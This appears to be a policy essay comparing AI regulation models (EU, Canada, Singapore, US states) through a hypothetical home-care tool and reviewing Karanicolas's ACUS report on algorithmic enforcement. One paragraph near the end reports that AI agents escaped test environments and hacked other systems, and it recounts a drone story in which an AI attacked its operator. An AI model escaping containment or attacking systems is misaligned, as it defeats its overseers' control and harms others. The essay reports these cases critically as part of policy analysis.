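Poorer countries now have more AI policies of their own. The African Union released a continental AI strategy in July 2024, and by July 2025 about 13 African countries had strategies or draft policies, according to Okolo and Raji. The continental strategy, which is not binding, covers environmental risks, such as electronic waste and data centers that threaten water supplies, and risks to African values, such as the erosion of local knowledge. The EU's risk levels are not organized around either concern. The difference supports Karanicolas's prediction that different authors would notice different things.

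The UN has also given more countries a formal role. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel to summarize the evidence on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance open to all member states. It scheduled the Dialogue's first meeting for Geneva in July 2026. The panel's 40 members received three-year terms in February 2026, according to Education News Canada's *Dal researcher appointed to UN's new scientific panel on artificial intelligence* (2026). Rita Orji, a Dalhousie computer scientist from Nigeria, is one of only two Canadians on the panel, which shows why counting members by nationality is a poor way to measure whose experience gets heard.

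Neither UN body can make binding rules, so they widen participation in discussions about AI more than in decisions. Meanwhile, the Brussels Effect continues de jure, as other countries pass laws that resemble the EU's. Vietnam, for example, passed a law in December 2025 that, like the EU's AI Act, sorts AI systems by risk.

### One home-care tool under four models

In his 2024 ACUS report, Karanicolas compares the AI Act with Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, Singapore's voluntary framework and several US state laws and bills. All come from wealthy jurisdictions. This selection is somewhat at odds with *Challenging Minority Rule*, but ACUS wanted advice for US agencies, and few poorer countries had working rules to study.

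Home care is a good test because governments have already automated decisions about it badly. The report describes how automated decisions about Medicaid, the US public health insurance program for people with low incomes, drastically cut services for housebound patients in Arkansas, Idaho and elsewhere. Officials ignored complaints until legal aid and civil liberties lawyers sued. Suppose a public agency now buys a tool that scores a patient's questionnaire answers and recommends weekly hours of care, which a nurse then approves.

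| Model | Does it cover the tool? | What must someone assess? | What does the public see? | Who can stop the tool? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, as high-risk, but the duties start in December 2027 | Data, accuracy, security, human oversight and effects on rights | An entry in a public database | National regulators |
| Canada's directive | Only if a federal institution uses it | Likely impact, and bias in the data | The impact assessment | The institution, or the Treasury Board for the highest-impact systems |
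| Singapore's framework | Only if the organization volunteers | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory | The organization itself |
| California's AB 302 | Yes, if a state agency uses it | Nothing new, though the agency must report its safeguards | An inventory in a report to the legislature | Nobody, under this law |

#### The EU

The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if public authorities use it to decide who gets essential services, including healthcare. The nurse's approval would not take the tool out of this category, because the tool profiles individual patients. Before selling it, the vendor must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements, which the vendor can do itself for a tool like this one. The agency must separately assess the effects on people's fundamental rights, and a patient can ask the agency to explain what part the tool played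 in her case.

Karanicolas points out that the vendor must repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification", but some AI systems change gradually after release, and it is hard to say when many small changes add up to a substantial one. He gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7 percent of worldwide turnover. That maximum applies to banned uses of AI, while the maximum for breaches of the high-risk duties is €15 million or 3 percent. Each country decides how far its own public bodies can be fined.

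These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI inside products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. EU data protection law already limits decisions that a machine makes alone, but a nurse approves the decisions in this case. For now, the home-care patient has very little protection under the strictest of the four models. The delay also weakens the EU's example, since other countries are copying duties that nobody has yet tried to enforce.

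#### Canada

Canadian officials have worked under their directive for years. Its requirements depend on the impact level assigned by an Algorithmic Impact Assessment. At the lower levels, an institution must test its data for bias and give a general explanation of common results. Higher levels add peer review, a meaningful explanation of any denial, and human involvement in the decision. The highest level also requires approval from the Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees government administration. The institution must also publish the assessment and say on its website that it uses automation.

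But the directive covers only the federal government, as the Canadian Science Policy Centre's *Building Trust through Governance* points out, and provinces run most home care in Canada. All these duties would apply if Veterans Affairs Canada used the tool to decide how much help a former soldier gets at home, but none would if Nova Scotia used the same tool for the veteran's neighbor.

In *To Err is Human, to Audit Divine*, Karanicolas (2019) assessed the directive in the month the government adopted it, two years before he joined UCLA. (He posted the paper online in May 2020, so some lists give that year.) In the abstract, he calls the transparency provisions "a game-changer" but recommends a wider scope and a specific procedure for complaints, including a formal way to report biased results. The Arkansas patients lacked a complaints procedure. A patient who loses ten hours of care sees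 only her own case, so someone has to collect many complaints to notice that the tool is cutting hours for everyone with the same illness.

By 2024 Karanicolas was still describing limits to the directive, which recommends that institutions consult the communities they affect but does not require it because of cost and logistics. He also found, encouragingly, that departments often ask Treasury Board staff for help with assessments even when they don't have to. This informal practice may improve assessments more than another mandatory form would.

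Canada has not extended this approach to the whole economy. Osler's *Finding the balance* (2026) says the country relies on general laws and sector-specific rules. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, wants to stop "over-indexing on warnings and regulation", according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Canada still has no meaningful AI regulation*. The government published a national strategy, *AI for All*, in June 2026. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *The Global Significance of Canada's New AI Strategy*, urge other middle powers to emulate the strategy's focus on the rule of law. The Centre's *Think Twice* is more critical, saying the government acknowledges public skepticism and then concludes that Canadians need to trust in AI's promise.

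More usefully, the Law Commission of Ontario (2025) asked for a statute governing the federal government's own AI, with public registers, audits and remedies. A future cabinet would find a statute harder to weaken than a directive. But a federal statute would not cover the Nova Scotia patient unless the provinces passed their own.

#### Singapore

Singapore's government wrote its Model AI Governance Framework as guidance, mainly for private organizations. It suggests keeping records of where data came from, using separate data for training and testing, and reviewing risks continually. Organizations can check themselves with a testing toolkit called AI Verify. A home-care provider could learn a lot from this guidance but could also ignore it.

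The framework recommends more human involvement as risk rises, and defines risk as the severity of a harm multiplied by its probability. If the provider gives a dangerous cut in care a severity of 90 out of 100 and a 1 percent chance, its risk score is 0.9. A confusing letter with a severity of 5 and a 30 percent chance scores 1.5, so it would get more human involvement.

Apart from the fear of driving companies away, Chesterman defends the light approach by arguing that most existing laws can govern most uses of AI, and that the difficulty is in applying them. Discrimination, for example, is illegal whether a person or a machine does it. This approach works for the home-care patient if an existing law gives her a claim and she can find out that a tool was involved, but the framework doesn't guarantee that she can find out. Singapore later added voluntary guidance on generative AI in 2024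 and on AI agents in January 2026.

#### The US states

California's AB 302, a 2023 law, requires the state's technology department to list every "high-risk automated decision system" that state agencies use, develop or buy. The definition covers healthcare and includes systems that assist a human decision, so a nurse's approval doesn't exempt a system. The list must describe the data each system uses and any measures against bias.

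The department's first inventory, in 2025, reported no high-risk systems. That is hard to believe of a government that size, particularly since California's prison system was using software to score inmates' risk of reoffending. The department had relied on agencies to identify their own systems, and an agency that answers "none" avoids the paperwork. The law also covers only state agencies, but county social workers assess patients for California's main home-care program, so a county could buy the tool without appearing in even an accurate inventory.

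Maryland passed a similar law in 2024. It requires a public inventory of high-risk AI but leaves a committee of officials to define "high-risk". California's experience suggests that checking agencies' answers matters more than the definition. Three Illinois bills that would have required impact assessments or annual reports on agencies' AI lapsed when the legislative session ended in January 2025.

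Of the proposals, Washington's SB 5356, which legislators had discussed in various forms since at least 2021, would have helped the patient most. The bill would have required the agency to tell her that it used an automated tool, how much a human had reviewed the result and how to contest it. She could then have appealed any decision the tool informed, if the decision affected a legal right, duty or privilege. In Arkansas and Idaho, clients' complaints got that kind of attention only after their lawyers went to court.

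## AI in law enforcement by government agencies

Karanicolas includes the home-care failures in Arkansas and Idaho among the cautionary examples in his report for ACUS, which in August 2023 had asked for a study of how agencies could use algorithmic tools to enforce the law "fairly, accurately, and efficiently". He spent a year on the report and thanks 25 experts by name. They include Kevin De Liban, who had fought the Arkansas algorithm in court, and Barry Johnson, the chief data officer of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency. Karanicolas also discussed early findings with audiences at Yale, UCLA and Sacramento. He based his conclusions on these conversations, official documents and other scholars' work, and did not test any system himself.

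### What agencies were using

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, has a tool called CIRA that learns from past data which company filings look suspicious. Another SEC tool, ATLAS, looks for insider trading by comparing the behavior of traders who made money with that of traders who lost it.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) worked with the University of Chicago on a model that helps choose which facilities to inspect for breaches of a federal waste law. Karanicolas reports a 47 percent improvement in detecting violations, a figure taken from the EPA's own list of AI projects. He gives no starting rate, so it is unclear how many more violations the model would help inspectors find. The project was a proof of concept, and a national program might do better or worse.

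It is hard to say how much AI the government had. An ACUS study found 157 uses in 2020, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) later counted more than 1,200 current and planned uses, and the government's own database listed just over 700 in September 2024.

### Can an accurate system still do damage?

Karanicolas argues that using AI in tax enforcement can leave an agency worse off, because enforcement depends on cooperation. Most people file tax returns without an auditor chasing them. If they think a machine treats them arbitrarily, some may stop cooperating, and the agency could lose more than it gained from better audits.

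He also worries that staff who leave judgments to software may lose their expertise, which is part of the reason Congress gives agencies power. He cites Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron's remark that if contractors' software does the enforcing, Congress could hire the contractors directly and do without the agency. Relying on software also creates a legal risk, because courts can overturn "arbitrary" or "capricious" agency decisions and officials will struggle to defend an output they can't explain.

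His evidence on trust is thin. He cites survey data showing that people who consider agencies expert also tend to consider them legitimate, and that support for government AI tends to go with trust in government, but these are correlations. The failures he describes show only that systems that treat people badly lose public confidence, which is a much weaker claim. One example is COMPAS, a score that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend, which was biased against Black defendants, according to a 2016 investigation. An SEC tool that reliably caught insider traders might well increase public confidence.

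### The Arkansas patients

Arkansas nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled patient needed. In 2016 the state gave the decision to an algorithm. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, a woman with cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of care a week to 32. A lawsuit over the cuts exposed errors in how the software handled cerebral palsy and diabetes. Karanicolas recounts that patients had realized the results were wrong while officials and the system's designers still insisted the software was working as intended.

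More disclosure alone would not have helped them much, since they already knew something was wrong but could not make officials act. This is the best support for Karanicolas's view that accountability requires influence as well as information. He uses a Council of Europe scale that rises from information through consultation and dialogue to partnership, where outsiders share in decisions. He wants agencies to aim for partnership and to consult people throughout a system's life.

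He advises agencies to hold some meetings outside office hours, help with childcare and travel, translate technical assessments into plain language, and train community groups to question them. He says agencies might also pay participants, if this doesn't create bad incentives. His most useful suggestion is to require an agency to redo its risk assessment once enough people win appeals against a system's decisions.

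Enforcement agencies need some secrecy, since insider traders could evade the SEC's software if they knew what it flags, much as spammers could evade a platform's filter. Karanicolas would let an agency withhold information only if releasing it would clearly harm the administration of justice and that harm outweighed the public interest in release.

### Human review

Agencies often answer fears about automation by promising that a person will check the result. Karanicolas finds this unsatisfactory because people tend to defer to automated recommendations. Many enforcement decisions also involve value judgments, so the reviewer has no single right answer to compare with the machine's.

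Careful review can also use up much of the time that software saves. Suppose an official spends 30 minutes on each of 1,000 fraud files, or 500 hours in all. If she approves the software's recommendation on each file after two minutes, the work takes about 33 hours, but she has hardly reviewed anything. If she reads each file closely enough to disagree, she may need 25 minutes, which saves the agency only 83 hours, not counting the cost of the software. Karanicolas asks whether agencies should ban AI from some very sensitive roles except as a research tool for staff.

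This argument is weaker against the EPA's model, which only helps decide where to send an inspector. The inspector still examines the site, and the savings come from fewer wasted trips. But Karanicolas admits that research tools can influence a decision long before anyone signs it, so his proposed ban would be hard to apply. He advises agencies to treat a tool's influence as a matter of degree, whether or not a human formally decides.

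### What risk assessments miss

Karanicolas wants to keep risk assessments but thinks they give more weight to harms that officials can easily count, such as errors, than to harms that are hard to quantify, such as a loss of public trust. He cites an example from the legal scholar Daniel Farber, in which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assumed that certain wastes would have no effect on the environment because they would lie in a sealed repository. The commission later acknowledged that the risk of a leak was unknown and was not zero, but in effect still treated it as zero. A proposed disposal site then turned out to have cracks in its bedrock that could let water in and nuclear material out.

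AI is likely to produce more surprises of this kind, so Karanicolas tells assessors to consider worst cases even when they seem remote, and to presume that a system will spread beyond its first approved use. General-purpose AI makes this harder. An assessor can list what a fraud score is for, but staff may use a chatbot for hundreds of tasks that nobody listed. Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2025) point out in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that policymakers designed many of their tools in response to task-specific AI and built in assumptions about it.

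Officials assessing a system also tend to assume that the agency will adopt it. They ask which safeguards would make it acceptable, and seldom whether the agency should have it at all. Farrar (2026), in *Harvard Expert*, reports a similar complaint from Alexander Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who says governments should not passively accept AI as inevitable. Karanicolas included "Go/No-Go decisions" in his Sacramento summary of the NIST risk framework, so agencies can refuse a system in principle, but the officials assessing it often want it.

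Evidence gathered after launch can mislead developers, because some errors are easier to see than others. If software rates a defendant as low risk and he commits another crime after a judge releases him, everyone can see the mistake. If it wrongly rates another defendant as high risk, she stays in jail, and nobody learns that she would have stayed out of trouble. Developers who correct only the visible mistakes will make the software harsher. The EPA similarly can't find violations at sites it never visits, but it can inspect a few sites at random, while courts can't so easily release defendants at random to test the software's predictions.

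### His view of existential risk

Karanicolas wanted agencies to take remote worst cases seriously, but he was dismissive of the largest one, that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future. In December 2024 he called this existential risk "supposed" and wrote that many experts thought such fears reflected excitement about AI more than reality. His example was a widely shared story about a military drone that attacked its own operator, which turned out to be a thought experiment.

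His colleague John Villasenor, a co-director of ITLP, had also complained of "doomsaying" and "fearmongering" in UCLA's magazine Blueprint (2023). Other legal scholars were more worried. *Systemic Regulation of AI* (2024), an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, opens with an experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a request for help obtaining live 1918 influenza virus to release it.

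AI agents have since done some of what happens in the debunked drone story. Reuters reported in December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had both disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. Harvard Law Today's *When AI goes rogue, who should keep it in check?* (2026) covers a forum on how government should respond to a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. These incidents don't prove that AI will end civilization, but the drone story no longer fairly represents the evidence for that risk. Karanicolas's advice about unlikely disasters now seems a better guide than his dismissal of that risk.

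### Planning to switch a system off

Karanicolas makes a stronger case about more ordinary hype. The US patent office tested a search tool called Sigma but never deployed it, because it improved efficiency only for users with a computer science background. Staff at the federal Medicare and Medicaid agency tried software for finding outdated rules and complained of false positives and the work of checking them. AI has improved so much since then that these trials are weak evidence about the tools an agency could buy today, but an agency still needs a plan in case a tool it buys works poorly.

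Karanicolas wants officials to plan a system's retirement before they adopt it, because people who have spent years and millions on a project don't like to abandon it. An enforcement agency has another reason to delay, since admitting that a tool was unreliable helps everyone who is appealing a decision based on it. Karanicolas argues that waiting makes things worse, because if a court eventually rejects the tool, the ruling could taint years of cases.

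Michigan's experience supports his argument, though he does not discuss it. In 2013 the state spent more than $47 million on a system for detecting unemployment fraud and cut hundreds of jobs in the process. The system wrongly accused 40,000 people of fraud, and some lost wages or tax refunds, according to KOB's *UNM professor highlights major concerns over AI*. The state agreed to pay $20.8 million in damages and replaced the software. With so many jobs gone, going back to the old way would have been difficult. Under a serious plan for retiring an AI system, the agency would keep enough trained people to take over, set in advance the error rate at which it must stop using the system, and explain how it will reopen past decisions.

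### The price of caution

All these safeguards take time, and some may not make an agency more legitimate. Karanicolas cites *The Procedure Fetish*, in which University of Michigan law professor Nicholas Bagley argues that agencies already get legitimacy from their place in the constitutional system and don't earn it simply by adding procedures. The Federal Reserve is among the most trusted agencies, although its decisions involve relatively little formal procedure.

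Bagley's argument is strongest for a tool like the EPA's. If the agency must hold forums, train community groups and negotiate an assessment before it can improve how it chooses inspections, illegal waste may stay where it is for another year. Polluters could also afford to attend every meeting. But procedure helped the Arkansas patients. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court upheld an order against the algorithm because officials had not given the public proper notice of the change. A requirement that people can use to stop a harmful decision seems worth the time and effort, but a forum that officials can ignore may not be.

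Rejecting a tool can also hurt people. Karanicolas says that a tool making fewer errors than human staff "should not be the end of the conversation", since people may still find the machine less fair. Suppose an agency makes 100,000 decisions a year, and its staff get 8 percent wrong while a tool would get 5 percent wrong. Rejecting the tool to protect the agency's reputation would mean 3,000 more wrong decisions every year. Public discomfort alone is a poor reason to do that, but it could be justified if the tool's errors fell mainly on one group or were much harder to appeal.

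The method a new tool replaces may also be unfair. According to *Risk Identification in AI Regulation* in The Regulatory Review, researchers at Stanford and the Treasury found racial disparities in the IRS's existing audit systems, and the IRS overhauled its audits of a tax credit for low earners. An assessment of only the new tool would miss such disparities.

### Who should oversee the agencies?

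Safeguards would cost less if agencies didn't each have to invent their own. Karanicolas wants a central body that would at least publish a list of the government's AI systems with their risk assessments and develop shared measures of problems such as bias. It could also have the power to make agencies comply. Some scholars go further and propose licensing, for example by an "FDA for algorithms" that would approve algorithms before sale, as the Food and Drug Administration does with medicines.

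He is less clear about who should do this. In his summary, he calls FedRAMP, which authorizes cloud services for federal use, the most comprehensive model, but he later doubts that it can handle the job. The doubt is reasonable, because FedRAMP mainly checks security, and a secure system can still wrongly cut a patient's care. He thinks a new standalone body may be best in the long run. As he and Kwoka found with information commissions, an independent body is freer to criticize agencies but may have more trouble changing them. Advice alone has a poor record. When the GAO made recommendations about AI to 19 agencies, only 10 fully agreed to comply.

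### What ACUS adopted

ACUS adopted *Using Algorithmic Tools in Regulatory Enforcement* on December 12, 2024, three days after the date on Karanicolas's report. It is nonbinding advice to agencies and leaves out most of his stronger proposals.

| Subject | Karanicolas | ACUS |
|---|---|---|
| Public trust | Assess the effect on confidence in the agency | Consider the effect on how the public sees the agency |
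| Surprises | Consider worst cases, even remote ones | Consider unexpected outcomes |
| Disclosure | Publish risk assessments | List tools and their data sources online |
| Participation | Share some decisions with outside groups | Ask affected people about benefits and harms |
| Individual harm | Consider individual remedies | Provide an effective complaints process |
| Retirement | Plan for it from the start | Nothing |
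| Banned uses | Consider bans where a use affects fundamental rights | Nothing |
| Central oversight | An independent body with enforcement powers | A council of agencies' AI officers that shares information |

ACUS also weakened its own text slightly. A draft dated December 9 would have had agencies disclose the algorithmic tools they use to find violations. The final version covers only tools they "meaningfully" use and doesn't define the word, so an agency could argue that a model that only suggests sites to inspect isn't covered.

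On two points, though, ACUS is more specific than the recommendations at the end of his report. It tells agencies to train staff in a tool's limits, and to disclose in notices of enforcement actions when a tool provided a "meaningful basis" for the action. ACUS kept the term "algorithmic tools", which Karanicolas had rejected as too broad, but solved most of that problem with a footnote excluding basic computing tools.

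### Federal policy since 2024

The federal policies behind both documents changed almost at once. Karanicolas had relied on President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and on a March 2024 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which supervises federal agencies for the president. The memo required agencies to publicly report their AI uses and identify those that could affect people's rights or safety. He considered this central record of AI uses a vital addition.

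President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025. Three days later he issued Executive Order 14179 against earlier policies that he called "barriers" (Wong, 2025, *Experts discuss AI implications following Trump administration executive order*). In April OMB replaced the 2024 memo. The new version puts more weight on adopting AI quickly, but it still requires impact assessments, human oversight and a way to appeal for "high-impact" uses. Agencies had a year to comply and must stop using high-impact systems that fall short, unless they get a waiver. This requirement is closer to a retirement rule than anything ACUS adopted, although it doesn't include a plan for taking systems out of use.

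Public inventories also remained, because they are based on an order from Trump's first term. The Regulatory Review's *The Perils and Promise of AI in Regulatory Enforcement*, by ACUS's deputy research director, presents the ACUS recommendation as consistent with the new policy, which was easier because the recommendation proposes no bans and no new regulator.

The public inventories list tools such as fraud detectors and chatbots but leave out sensitive uses, including some of the most contested, so they do little to settle debates about those uses. In March 2026 a federal judge temporarily blocked the Defense Department from treating the AI company Anthropic as a supply chain risk. According to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, the dispute has intensified a debate over how law should constrain the executive branch's use of AI, including whether the government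 should use language models in lethal autonomous weapons.

### When to legislate

Karanicolas warns legislators about what commentators call the "avocado ripeness problem". Early on, lawmakers can't see a new technology's risks clearly enough to regulate it well, but soon people depend on it too much to accept limits, just as an avocado seems to go from too hard to too soft with hardly any time between. He found the phrase in a review by Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor who had once concluded from research, according to Boston University, that governments should not rush to automate law enforcement.

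Karanicolas is more worried that lawmakers will act too late on government AI than too early. Congress has failed for decades to update federal privacy law, and he says the country can't risk the same delay here. He would accept a politically workable measure now and leave a new oversight body for later.

The metaphor is a little misleading because legislators can act in stages. They could require inventories and notices while a technology is new, then add bans or licensing as its harms become clearer. Waiting has drawbacks even if agencies stretch old laws to cover new systems. In *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) compare stretching old laws to hasty patches that make software harder to fix later, and they want Congress to create an expert agency.

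Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, says in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach to AI Policy* that new members of Congress want AI regulation, but that the president, who prefers light regulation, could veto any bill. Rules for the government's own AI might be easier to pass than rules for companies. They would avoid most of the constitutional objections to licensing private products, and the next president could not revoke them unilaterally.
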